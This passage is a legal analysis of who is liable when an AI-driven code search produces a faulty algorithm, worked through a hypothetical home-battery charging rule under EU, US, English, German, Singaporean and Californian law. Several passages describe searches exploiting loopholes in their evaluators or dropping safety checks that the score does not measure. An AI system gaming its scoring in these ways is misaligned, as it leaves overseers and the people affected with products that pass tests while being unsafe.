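A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving, among other defences, that the defect probably did not exist when it first sold the product. The Directive removes this defence where the defect comes from software under the manufacturer's control, and a manufacturer that can still send updates keeps control. If the battery company had sold its batteries with a safe charging rule and installed rule B through an update a year later, it could not avoid liability by showing that the batteries were safe when sold.

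Such an update may even make an old battery count as a new product. It does so if it changes the battery's performance in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment and also increases the danger, which lawyers call a substantial modification. Jones Day points out that such a modification, if made after the Directive takes effect, can bring an older product under the new rules.

The claimant has three years to sue, counted from when they knew or should have known about the damage, the defect and who was liable. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product was first sold or put to use, unless the claimant has already started proceedings. For injuries that are slow to appear, the limit is 25 years. A substantial modification starts a new ten-year period, but an ordinary update does not. The ten-year limit can matter for discovered code because a fault can stay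 dormant that long. If the first night cold enough to trigger a battery's fault comes in its eleventh winter, the owner can no longer claim under the Directive.

### New code and known hazards

The most tempting defence for the battery company is the development risk defence. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The company could argue that nobody could have known rule B was dangerous, because the rule did not exist until the search produced it.

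This argument depends on the program being new, but battery engineers have long known that fast charging in the cold can cause hazardous lithium deposits. The Directive's standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, so the company's own ignorance is irrelevant. The defence also requires that the defect could not have been discovered, but one charge in a cold chamber would have shown that rule B exceeded the safe current.

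Courts rejected stronger versions of this argument under the 1985 directive, whose wording was very similar. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused the defence in a case about a mineral water bottle that had exploded because of a fine crack. The danger of exploding bottles was already known, and the court held that this ruled out the defence even assuming that no available inspection could have found the crack. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The English High Court held that the defence was unavailable once the risk was known, even though for part of the period no test could show which bags of blood carried the virus.

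The battery company is in a worse position than either of those defendants, because it could have found the defect in every battery by testing one copy of the code. The English ruling left very little of the defence. Courts elsewhere are free to read it more broadly, but even a court that did so would have little reason to apply it here.

The defence has a better chance if the hazard is also new. For example, a search might find a rule that charges the battery in a new pattern of rapid pulses, which might cause a kind of wear that no researcher has described. Searches may be more likely than engineers to produce such cases, because engineers tend to stay close to familiar practice. Even then, the company would probably lose if a standard ageing test would have revealed the damage, because a defect can be discovered before anyone can explain it. The Directive also refers to knowledge during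 the period in which the manufacturer keeps control of the product, so a company that can still update its batteries after selling them seems to have to keep following the research.

The same undiscoverable defect could lead to compensation if the battery was sold in Finland but not if it was sold in Germany. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence altogether, as the Directive allows, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering.

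### Whether the search service is liable

The homeowner may also want to sue Google, which is less likely to run out of money than a small battery company. The Directive makes the manufacturer of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer of the finished product, and the injured person can claim the full amount from either. Whether this rule applies to a search service depends on what the service has manufactured.

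AlphaEvolve is not a component of the battery. A component is an item, physical or not, that someone integrates into a product or connects to it. The search software never goes into the battery, just as a lathe never goes into the parts it cuts. The software is itself a product, though, and could be defective. It worked as intended in the battery example, but if a bug in Google's code had swapped two candidates and returned one that the evaluator had rejected, the homeowner could have argued that the defective software caused the fire.

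The charging rule is a component, and both companies arguably made it. Google's models generated the lines that differ from the seed program. The battery company supplied the seed program and the evaluator, and chose which candidate to install. The Directive's phrase "develops, manufactures or produces" could describe either contribution. No court has applied the phrase to a program produced by search, because the Directive does not yet apply.

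Google could also argue that it has not supplied a product, because AlphaEvolve returns its candidates as source code, the text that programmers read and edit. A recital excludes information from the definition of a product, such as media files, e-books and "the mere source code of software". BVMed (2026), an association of medical technology companies, also says in its slides on the German bill that pure source code is not a product. Google's argument holds if the exclusion covers a candidate sent to a customer for testing and installation.

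A narrower reading seems more likely to prevail. The recital groups source code with books and films, which suggests that it concerns code as something to read. It also treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it. If sending source code were enough, any software company could avoid liability by leaving the customer to turn the code into a running program. Google's strongest argument is that the drafters extended the law to another kind of instruction file, the digital designs that control 3D printers and machine tools, but chose not to treat source code the same way. This dispute doesn't help the battery company, because it sells a battery with the program running inside it.

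Even if Google is a component manufacturer, it can avoid liability by proving that the defect is attributable to the finished product's design or to the main manufacturer's instructions. The evaluator is probably as exact a set of instructions as a supplier could receive. The defence would probably succeed here, because the battery company asked for the shortest charging time and left freezing temperatures off its list of tests, and the scores Google received did not indicate any danger.

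The defence is weaker if the models introduce a mistake that the instructions didn't call for. Suppose the charging rule counts milliseconds in a 32-bit number. The counter returns to zero after about 49.7 days, and the rule then miscalculates how long the battery has rested and charges it too hard. The evaluator simulates one charge at a time, so it doesn't detect the error. Nobody asked for that counter, and experienced programmers know to avoid this mistake. Google could reply that the battery company should have run longer tests. But under the Directive, somebody else's failure doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability, even if it contributed to the damage.

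Close collaboration would also weaken the defence. Google staff worked on FM Logistic's project and advised at least one of the mathematicians on scoring. If Google's engineers helped write the battery evaluator and chose the test temperatures, the instructions would no longer come only from the battery company.

Google can't use its terms of service to limit what the homeowner may claim, although a contract between the companies can affect which of them finally pays. If the battery company instead runs a free, open-source search tool that volunteers maintain outside any business, the Directive does not apply to the volunteers, but the battery company is still liable for what it installs.

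### American law and the alternative design

In the United States, product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics. It separates manufacturing defects from design defects. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. Courts usually compare a product with the specification it was built from, which here is the code the company released. Every battery with rule B runs exactly that code, so a court would almost certainly treat the problem as one of design. The homeowner could still argue that the company intended its batteries never to exceed the safe current and that rule B departs from that intention.

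Under the Restatement, a product's design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Courts weigh the added safety against the cost and lost usefulness. American law on design defects is therefore less strict than the term "strict liability" suggests, because the test is close to whether the company made a reasonable choice. But the test compares two designs, so it can apply even if no human designed either one.

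Texas requires claimants by statute to prove that there was an alternative design, but California does not. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a claimant in California can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A claimant can also show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A Californian homeowner could probably win on the first ground, because ordinary consumers do not expect a battery to burn down the house on a cold night.

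In a state that does require an alternative, the claimant normally hires an expert to describe one, and the company replies that it would have been impractical. If the company has kept its search log, the claimant can point to Rule A, a working program that ran in the company's own evaluator before the sale. Its effect on charging time was already known, at 62 minutes compared with 48. Few juries would think that saving 14 minutes justified the risk of a fire. Because the program existed before the accident, the homeowner would also avoid Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally bars claimants from using a repair made after an accident to prove that the original design was defective.

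But a rejected candidate is not automatically a reasonable alternative. The search log records how each program scored on the tests the company chose. If nobody tested below freezing, the log doesn't show that rule A was safer than rule B. The homeowner's expert would have to run both in the cold, and could run every other candidate too. One of those thousands might be both safe and almost as fast as rule B.

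The company did not know how that candidate differed from the others when it made its choice, so it could object that this is hindsight. But it could have learned the difference from a cheap, available test for a known hazard. The Restatement's standard is whether the company could reasonably have adopted the alternative when it sold the product, and it is hard to argue that it could not have adopted a program already in its database.

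The company's better objection is that the rejected program may have other faults. An alternative design does not satisfy the Restatement if it prevents one accident but creates equal or greater dangers elsewhere. Most candidates received less scrutiny than the winner, and a program that is gentle on the battery in freezing weather might overheat it in August. The homeowner therefore has to test the proposed alternative as thoroughly as the company should have tested rule B. Most of the thousands of candidates will be useless as alternatives because they are broken or nearly identical to the winner.

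The seed program may serve better than any of them. It is often the rule the company was already selling, with years of use behind it, so the company cannot easily call it impractical. Another strong candidate is rule B with a separate check that reduces the current in the cold. This version still charges fast at room temperature, so the company gives up very little for the added safety.

In Europe, the search log is useful evidence, but the homeowner's claim doesn't depend on it because the Directive doesn't require the homeowner to show an alternative. The Directive also prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one has reached the market.

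### Software in American courts

The battery is a physical object, so an American court would readily treat it, including its software, as a product. It is less certain that a court would treat a discovered algorithm as a product if a company supplied it without a physical device. The Restatement defines products mainly as tangible goods, but it also covers other things when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible goods.

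In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court refused to apply New Jersey's product liability law to an algorithm that estimated whether defendants could safely be released before trial, because the algorithm was neither tangible nor distributed commercially. More recent rulings on consumer software have allowed product liability claims, at least at an early stage. In 2023, a federal judge in California examined social media platforms feature by feature and allowed design claims over some features, such as inadequate parental controls. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed.

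*Garcia* also bears on the search service. The claimant sued Google too, and the judge allowed a claim that it was liable as the maker of a component, the underlying language model. Under the Restatement, a component supplier is liable if the component itself is defective, or if the supplier substantially participates in integrating it and the integration makes the finished product defective. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided the claim on full evidence. A search service is one step further from the injury, because its model writes the component but does not run inside the product. As in Europe, Google's position would be weaker if its engineers had helped design the evaluator.

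American strict liability generally applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so it usually doesn't cover a company that uses a discovered algorithm only in its own operations. The European definition of a manufacturer, however, includes those who make a product for their own use.

### Losses that fall outside

Even a claimant who proves everything can recover only certain losses. The table applies both systems to the battery fire, assuming the company sold the battery in a country where the Directive is in force. The American answers are general rules, and the details differ by state.

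| Loss | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| A resident's burns | Yes | Yes |
| The house, owned by the resident | Yes | Yes |
| The same house, owned by a property company | No | Yes |
| Tools in the garage used only for work | No | Yes |
| The battery itself | No | No |
| A day's takings at a café after the fire closes the street | No | No |

The Directive compensates only individuals and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, so a van that its owner uses for both deliveries and holidays is covered. Insurers that have paid a resident can take over that person's claim. The old rule excluding the first €500 of property damage is gone. American law is more generous to businesses because it usually treats a company's building as property separate from the product that damaged it.

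The café's loss is pure economic loss, meaning money lost without any injury or property damage to the person claiming it. Both systems normally exclude it from product liability. This exclusion matters because most of the discovered algorithms that companies have publicly described are used to schedule computers, plan routes or train models, and their most likely failures cost money. If the scheduling rule from the earlier hospital example stops bookings for a morning, the hospital has no claim under the Directive for the cost of extra staff. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes the same point about AI agents that spend their users' money. A company that sells one under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for the money the agent loses.

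Product liability law in Europe covers some data loss. Suppose a company releases a discovered rule for merging database files, like the one Google uses in Spanner, and the rule corrupts stored records. A person who loses family photographs can claim the cost of restoring them, unless they can retrieve a copy for free. A firm that loses its accounts cannot claim, and neither can a self-employed person whose files were partly for work.

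If a warehouse in Poland began using a discovered routing rule next year and the rule overloaded a forklift that then crushed a worker's foot, the injury would be covered even though the warehouse never sold the software. National rules on workplace accidents might change how the worker claims. The warehouse would bear the loss from any damage to its shelves.

A buyer's location can also rule out a claim under the Directive. In the variant where the battery company expands from Spain to Norway, the new buyers live outside the Union. Jones Day reported in June that the Directive was still being considered for inclusion in the agreement that extends many EU rules to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Until Norway adopts it, buyers there have to rely on existing Norwegian law.

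The EU once planned a separate directive on liability for AI, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in early 2025. Lawmakers were still divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One Green member of the European Parliament argued, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The new Product Liability Directive already covers the charger, but the hospital with no bookings and the firm with no accounts must rely on their contracts or prove that somebody was at fault.

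## Negligence, contract and the argument that the machine did it

Negligence law makes people pay for harm they cause through carelessness, including some losses that the Product Liability Directive leaves out. A property company whose building burns down because of a home battery has no claim under the Directive, but it can sue the battery company under national rules on fault. To win, it has to show that the battery company was careless, even though nobody there wrote the charging rule that started the fire.

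In England and the United States, a claimant in negligence must prove four things. The defendant must have owed the claimant a duty of care, as manufacturers normally do to anyone whose body or property their products could damage. It must have breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable company would have taken. The breach must have caused the damage, and the damage must be of a kind that a reasonable company could have foreseen.

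In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group chaired by the judge Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English law applies to harm from AI. It concluded that existing law can largely cope without special rules, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, which have heard few such cases. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the statement defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". A fixed charging rule does not meet that definition, and the autonomous search that produced it ended before the company sold any batteries. A court would therefore have little reason to treat the battery company differently from any other manufacturer that released a badly tested part.

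### The conduct that a court judges

A program cannot be careless, so a court looks at what people did. If an engineer confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit when writing a charging rule by hand, the claimant can point to that mistake. When a search produces the same error, the claimant has to find fault with the evaluator, the testing of the winning rule, the decision to release it or the monitoring afterwards. The case against the battery company is strongest on the evaluator and the testing, because neither included temperatures below freezing. The release was also careless if the engineer who approved rule B never asked which conditions the tests covered. The claimant could fault the monitoring too if batteries had been reporting high currents on cold nights for a month before the fire and nobody had checked.

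Employers are liable for their employees' careless work, a rule called vicarious liability, so the claimant does not have to work out which engineer was at fault. This largely removes the problem of many hands within a single company, but the problem remains when different companies made the decisions. Engineers may still face consequences themselves. Seemann (2026), in *Releasing AI-generated software*, imagines a judge answering a programmer who blames the language model: "I can't send an LLM to prison, but I *can* sentence you." The judge's answer concerns criminal law, whereas in a civil claim the employer usually pays.

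How much testing is enough depends on what it costs and what it might prevent. The American judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A defendant is careless if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that a test in a cold chamber costs €5,000. An unsafe charging rule would burn down two houses over the life of the product, a loss of €600,000, and before the test there is a 2% chance that the search has returned such a rule. The expected loss is €12,000, so it is careless to skip the test. Courts seldom have the numbers to do this arithmetic, but they weigh the same factors.

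The formula suggests that an adopter should test a discovered algorithm more thoroughly than a hand-written one. In this example, the test is worth its cost whenever the chance of an unsafe rule exceeds 1 in 120. An experienced battery engineer might stay below that rate out of habit, but a search probably would not. Industry testing standards can help show what a reasonable company does, though a company that follows them may still be found negligent.

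Google has a stronger defence. It did not choose the tests, and a court would probably not expect it to guess that a customer had forgotten to include winter conditions. As in product liability, Google is more exposed if its engineers helped design the evaluator. It could also be negligent if it knew that searches tend to remove safety checks the evaluator does not measure and failed to warn customers.

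Claimants may find it hard to learn what either company did. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that American courts should deal with foundation models (the large general-purpose models that systems like AlphaEvolve use) mainly through negligence, but proposes adding a "malfunction doctrine". Under it, if a model clearly falls short of the safety that people can legitimately expect, the claimant could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. A court that accepted this doctrine for models could extend it to the code they produce.

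Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating risks, because what they find may help a claimant. This effect is weak for the battery company, since failing to test for a known hazard is itself careless. It is stronger for hazards that nobody has described yet, because a company that investigates them may create the only evidence against itself.

### Foreseeing the fire without foreseeing the code

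In a negligence case, the battery company could again plead that rule B was new, this time to argue that the fire was unforeseeable. English courts usually ask only whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), Post Office workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy of eight knocked one in, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could reach them, and the boy won.

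*Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964) went the other way. A worker knocked a cement cover into a bath of molten salt. No splash hurt anyone, but a minute or two later the heat changed the cover chemically, and the liquid erupted over a man standing nearby. The Court of Appeal found for the employer because nobody at the time knew that the cover could react this way. It treated an eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash, although both burn people. The two cases are hard to reconcile, and much depends on how broadly a judge describes the harm.

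The battery company loses on any plausible description. Skipping the cold test was careless because of the same hazard that burned the house down, and the company did not need to foresee the particular rule to be liable. This answers part of Matthias's argument about the lift, since the manufacturer can foresee that a lift which adapts to traffic will sometimes keep people waiting, even if it cannot predict who or when.

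The result is less certain in the earlier example of a pulsed charging pattern that causes an unknown kind of wear. If the wear causes a fire, that kind of harm is still foreseeable, but the claimant must also prove a breach, which is hard if no standard test would have revealed the damage. An unfamiliar mechanism therefore helps the company mainly in disputing that it was careless. Jurors may be less receptive to this defence than judges. Monroy suggests in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

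### Causation and lost money

The claimant also has to show that the fire would not have happened if the company had taken proper care. If the evaluator had included a freezing test, any program that passed it would have kept to the safe current at that temperature, so the claimant doesn't need to show which program the search would have selected. Nobody can reconstruct that, because the test would have changed the scores and therefore the choice of parents.

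Causation is harder to prove if the alleged carelessness is that nobody read the code, because the claimant must show that a competent reader would have noticed the danger. It is plausible that a reader would notice it in a rule of ten lines but doubtful in one of several hundred, especially if the danger arises because the search deleted a check.

Negligence, like product liability, does not normally compensate people who have lost only money. The hospital whose booking system fails for a morning again has no claim unless an exception applies. One exception protects people who reasonably rely on a careless statement, and a well-known case in which a company tried to blame its software was decided on that basis.

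### Blaming the machine

In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to his grandmother's funeral, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount after booking at full fare. Air Canada's policy required them to ask before the flight, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline was in effect arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" (quoted by the law firm Lerners). *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars.

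*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is weak authority because the tribunal handles small claims and the legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls its analysis rather superficial. But the tribunal rightly asked what care the airline had taken, and a court could ask the same about a company that releases a discovered algorithm.

A German court considered a more serious version of the argument in May 2026. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, had contained claims that a Munich publisher was known for dubious business practices and lured customers into subscription traps. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information and that users could check the summary by following the links. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) rejected both points. The summaries connected the publisher with companies that none of the linked pages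 associated with it, so the court treated them as Google's own statements. Because Google had introduced the AI and alone had influence over its algorithms, the court ruled that Google "must also be held accountable for its results".

The court also worried that the publisher would have nobody to sue if Google were not liable, because the linked websites had not made the false statements. The same reasoning applies to a discovered algorithm, which has no human author for the victim to sue instead. The argument from control is harder to apply, because Google controlled the whole system that produced the summaries, whereas a search for an algorithm involves two companies. In the battery example, the argument applies mainly to the battery company.

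The ruling is a limited precedent for negligence. It is a preliminary injunction ordering Google to stop making the statements, and German courts can grant one without finding the defendant at fault, whereas a claim for damages normally requires fault. Google said in June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). But other German courts have reasoned similarly. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, Vetrugno (2026) lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, and expects Germany's Federal Court of Justice to address the question in an appeal from Hamm.

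### California's ban on the defence

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, passed as Assembly Bill 316, has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that it autonomously caused the claimant's alleged harm. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

The ban changes less than it seems. In *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee reported knowing of no defendant who had succeeded with the banned argument, and noted that claimants still have to prove every element of their case. The committee's examples are mostly of AI that is running when the harm occurs, such as chatbots and self-driving cars. In the battery example, the AI finished its work months before the fire, so it is less obvious that the section applies.

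The answer depends on whether the AI is taken to be Rule B or AlphaEvolve, which the battery company used to produce the rule. California's definition requires a system that can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". AlphaEvolve meets this requirement, but Rule B probably does not, because it calculates a current by the same steps every time. The section does not require the AI to be running when the harm occurs, so alleging that AlphaEvolve caused the fire by producing the rule should be enough.

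The section does not specify who has to make the allegation about AI, so a company that blames the search is making it itself. On this reading, the ban applies once a defendant attempts the defence, even though the company might reply that the homeowner's claim concerns a battery and alleges nothing about AI. The opposing reading is that the ban covers only AI that acts directly on the victim. That would bar the defence for a chatbot but allow it for generated code, a distinction the legislature had no obvious reason to want.

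The homeowner gains little even if the section applies. Instead of arguing that the search acted alone, the company can argue that no reasonable engineer could have foreseen what it would find. The section allows evidence about foreseeability, but this argument fails in the battery example because the hazard was well known. The company may also argue that Google was partly at fault, but it cannot assign a share of the fault to AlphaEvolve, which is not a person or a legal entity.

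### Whose state of mind counts

Negligence law compares a defendant's conduct with that of a reasonable person, so it seldom matters what anyone was thinking. Other areas of law depend on what the defendant knew or intended, and these are harder to apply to code that nobody wrote.

*Quoine v B2C2* concerned trades on a cryptocurrency exchange that Quoine ran in Singapore. On 19 April 2017, a fault left the exchange with almost no orders, and its software began closing customers' positions by buying ether with bitcoin. The only seller was B2C2, a trading firm whose software offered ether at about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. B2C2's programmer had set that price as a fallback for when the software could not find enough other orders. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, and Quoine replied that the trades were void because its customers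 were mistaken about the price.

Under Singapore law, the defence of unilateral mistake generally requires the other side to have known of the mistake, or to have had reason to know of it and behaved badly. No one at B2C2 knew about the trades until they were over. Because the software always gave the same output for the same input, the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) considered the programmer's state of mind, including anything he learned between writing the code and the trades. It asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the software's price, and whether he had set out to exploit this. The majority found that the price was chiefly a protection against unexpected events, and B2C2 won the contract claim.

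The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords" and would have asked what a reasonable trader would think on learning what had happened. B2C2's programmer saw the trades the next morning and sent Quoine an urgent email about a "major Quoine database breakdown". Mance thought this reaction was decisive.

Suppose that B2C2 had found its trading rule by search, scoring candidates by their profit on a year of market data that included a few minutes when the exchange broke down. A rule that demands absurd prices whenever other orders disappear would earn so much in those minutes that the search would select it. The rule would be deterministic, like B2C2's real software, but no programmer would have decided that it should behave this way. The trial judge in *Quoine* treated the programmer as the person responsible for making the software work as it did.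 He left open how the law should treat AI that could be said to have "a mind of its own", but that description does not fit a fixed trading rule.

The most natural substitute for the programmer is whoever approved the release, since the majority's test already covers "the person running the algorithm" as well as the programmer. If that engineer saw that the profits came from the breakdown and released the rule anyway, a court could find that the firm knew it would be exploiting mistakes. If nobody examined where the profits came from, the firm had no actual knowledge. Courts treat people who deliberately avoid learning a fact as if they knew it, but a busy engineer who trusts the score has not done that.

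Knowledge may also be divided among several people. The person who assembled the data might know about the breakdown, and the reviewer might know about the absurd prices, without either knowing both. English courts have been reluctant to combine the innocent knowledge of several people into one guilty mind, at least in fraud cases since *Armstrong v Strain* (1952).

The majority's approach therefore gives the firm an advantage if its staff understand little about the winning code. Mance's test avoids this because it does not depend on what anyone thought beforehand, and it seems better for discovered algorithms. The majority objects that it is artificial to imagine a person reviewing trades that both sides had agreed to leave to computers, and that traders need to know whether a completed trade will stand. Exchanges can give traders much of that certainty by writing rules for cancelling obviously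 mistaken trades.

### Proposals to change the rules

The security expert Schneier proposes in *AI and Liability* (2026) that the law should treat AI agents as agents of the person or organisation that deploys them. If a company would be liable for a human employee's mistake, it should be liable when software makes the same mistake. Otherwise the law would reward companies for replacing people with machines. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin reach a similar position in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024). They argue that because AI programs have no intentions, the law should hold the people who design, deploy and use them to objective standards of behaviour. This approach would remove much of the difficulty in *Quoine*.

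The comparison with human agents fits discovered algorithms poorly. Vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have done something wrong, and it is unclear what a search has done wrong if it did exactly what its evaluator rewarded. Employers can also escape liability for acts unconnected with an employee's work. A company could claim on this basis that a search which exploited a loophole was no longer doing its job, which is another form of the argument that the machine acted alone.

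The search may also resemble an outside design firm more than an employee, and companies are generally not vicariously liable for the carelessness of independent contractors. There are exceptions for duties that a company cannot delegate. The UK taskforce expanded its analysis of these in its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). But if the battery company could present AlphaEvolve as a contractor, the homeowner might be worse off than under product liability, where it makes no difference who designed the part. These objections apply less to Ayres and Balkin's version because it judges the people behind the program by objective standards, which for a discovered algorithm is close to ordinary negligence.

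Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, argue that modern AI systems have "fluid agency", by which they mean that the systems' behaviour is partly random, changes as they interact with users and adapts to new contexts. They say this entangles human and machine contributions. Where reasonable record-keeping cannot separate them, they want the law to treat the two as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibility. For accidents, they would replace the inquiry into causation with strict or no-fault schemes that apply to whole enterprises or sectors.

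A search does have some of these features. It is partly random, and the mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve kept changing their goals in response to what it produced. A no-fault scheme would also spare the homeowner an argument between two companies about whose contribution mattered.

The strongest objection is that entanglement rarely prevents a court from deciding the case. The homeowner can win without knowing which lines came from the seed program and which from a language model, because anyone can identify the failure to test in the cold as a human omission. Search software can also record its contributions far more exactly than a chatbot conversation can, since it applies each edit to a known parent and stores the result. And a no-fault scheme gives nobody a reason to find out that a test was missing. Such a scheme might still be justified for injuries whose source is untraceable, but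 an injury caused by a discovered algorithm with a complete search log is a poor example.

### What contracts cover

Contracts matter most when the harm is financial. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* says that contracts will often settle how the parties share the risk, and that negligence becomes important where no contract exists. In the hospital example, the hospital has a contract with the company that supplies its booking system, and that company, which adopted the scheduling rule, has a contract with the search service.

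Suppose the hospital pays the supplier €20,000 a month and spends €90,000 on extra staff during the outage. Its contract limits compensation to a credit of 10% of the monthly fee, so it receives €2,000 and bears the other €88,000. The same clause would apply if a flooded server room had caused the outage, so the result doesn't depend on how the supplier obtained the rule.

If 50 hospitals receive the credit, the supplier loses €100,000 and may try to recover it from Google. Under Google Cloud's standard terms in 2025, however, Google did not promise that its services would be free of errors. Neither side was liable for the other's lost revenue or profits, and Google could argue that the credits are lost revenue. Liability for most other losses was capped at the fees the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, so a supplier that had spent €60,000 could recover at most that amount, and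 only if it showed that Google had broken the contract. A search that returned the highest-scoring program probably did what Google promised, even if the program later failed.

The same terms contained an indemnity, a promise to cover the customer's costs if somebody else makes a claim, for the output of certain generative AI services. It covered claims that the output infringed intellectual property, for example by copying protected code, but not output that malfunctioned. The terms also prohibited customers from using the services for activities in which a failure could reasonably be expected to cause death, injury or property damage. The examples given were nuclear facilities and air traffic control, so it is debatable whether the ban extended to designing a charging rule for home batteries. If it did, the battery company had breached its contract before the fire.

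Larger customers can negotiate better terms, and national law limits the liability a supplier can exclude. In England, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents businesses from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and generally lets them exclude liability for other losses caused by negligence only if the term is reasonable. Judges often accept a liability cap that two businesses knowingly agreed to.

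Discovered algorithms also weaken a common contractual protection, the supplier's promise that a program will conform to its specification. A discovered scheduling rule may have only a score in place of a specification, and the rule that caused the outage had an excellent score. A promise about results, such as keeping bookings available during a surge of a stated size, would protect the hospital better. It would also give the supplier a reason to include that surge in its evaluator.

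Insurance could give a company a reason to deny that AI caused a loss. If its liability policy excluded losses caused by AI, the insurer would have to decide whether the exclusion applied to ordinary code that an AI had produced earlier, much as a Californian court would under AB 316. After telling the homeowner that the search was to blame, the battery company would want to tell its insurer that the fire came from a simple formula with no AI in it.

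## Authorship rules and the person who signs for the code

Liability usually falls on the company, so a battery maker can pay for a house fire without any employee having to explain the charging rule. Scientific journals, by contrast, require named people to answer for published work, including parts that somebody else did. Their rules now also cover work that a machine did, which makes them a useful model for discovered algorithms.

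### Four conditions for authorship

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) writes recommendations that many medical journals follow. ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* sets four conditions, and an author has to meet all of them:

1. making a substantial contribution to the conception or design of the work, or to collecting, analysing or interpreting its data
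2. drafting the text or reviewing it critically
3. approving the final version
4. agreeing to be accountable for all aspects of the work, by ensuring that questions about its accuracy or integrity are investigated and resolved

A language model could arguably meet the first two, since it can propose an experiment, analyse the data and write the draft. The committee excludes chatbots because of the fourth, since they "cannot be responsible for the accuracy, integrity, and originality of the work". Better models would not change this, because even a model that can answer questions about a paper cannot undertake to pursue a complaint three years later, and it has no reputation to lose if it fails to.

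An author can meet the fourth condition without having done every part of the work or being able to explain every part unaided. Cardiologists can rely on a colleague's statistics if they know who did them, trust that person and will make sure any doubts are resolved. Similarly, an engineer who did not devise a charging rule could still agree to have faults in it investigated.

ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations in January of that year. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* states that humans are ultimately responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, and that authors, reviewers and editors should disclose which tool they used and why. Authors disclose this in the cover letter and in the paper itself, where they report help with writing in the acknowledgements and help with data analysis in the methods. ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*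 warns that failing to disclose may require corrective action and may in some circumstances count as misconduct.

Disclosure has limited value to someone investigating a failure, because it shows that a machine took part but not whether anyone checked the result. The four conditions also fit badly when a company divides the work. Suppose one engineer at the battery company wrote the evaluator, another read the winning code and a manager approved the release. None of them meets all four. ICMJE's remedy is to give everyone who meets the first condition the chance to review the draft and approve the final version. Software companies have no such custom, and the engineer who wrote the evaluator may never see the program it selected.

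### Contributors and guarantors

In *When Authorship Fails* (1997), Drummond Rennie, Veronica Yank and Linda Emanuel argued that a list of authors hides who did what. It can include senior people who did almost nothing and omit people who did a great deal, and when a paper turns out to be fraudulent, each author can say that someone else was responsible for the fraudulent part. They proposed replacing authors with a list of contributors that describes each person's work, as film credits do. Some contributors would also be guarantors, who would have made an extra effort to ensure the integrity of the whole project and would answer for all of it before and after publication.

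Journals adopted parts of this. ICMJE kept authorship but encourages journals to publish each person's contribution. It added the accountability condition in 2013. *The BMJ* asks for a guarantor who accepts full responsibility for the work, had access to the data and controlled the decision to publish.

The proposal suits discovered algorithms better than authorship does, because a list of contributors can describe a machine's work without implying that the machine is accountable for it. For the charging rule, the list would record that Google's models generated the code, that Google's software selected the parent programs, and that named engineers wrote the seed program and the evaluator. It would list the guarantor separately. *The BMJ*'s requirements for a guarantor also apply easily to discovered algorithms. The guarantor needs access to the search log and the test results, and control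 over the release decision.

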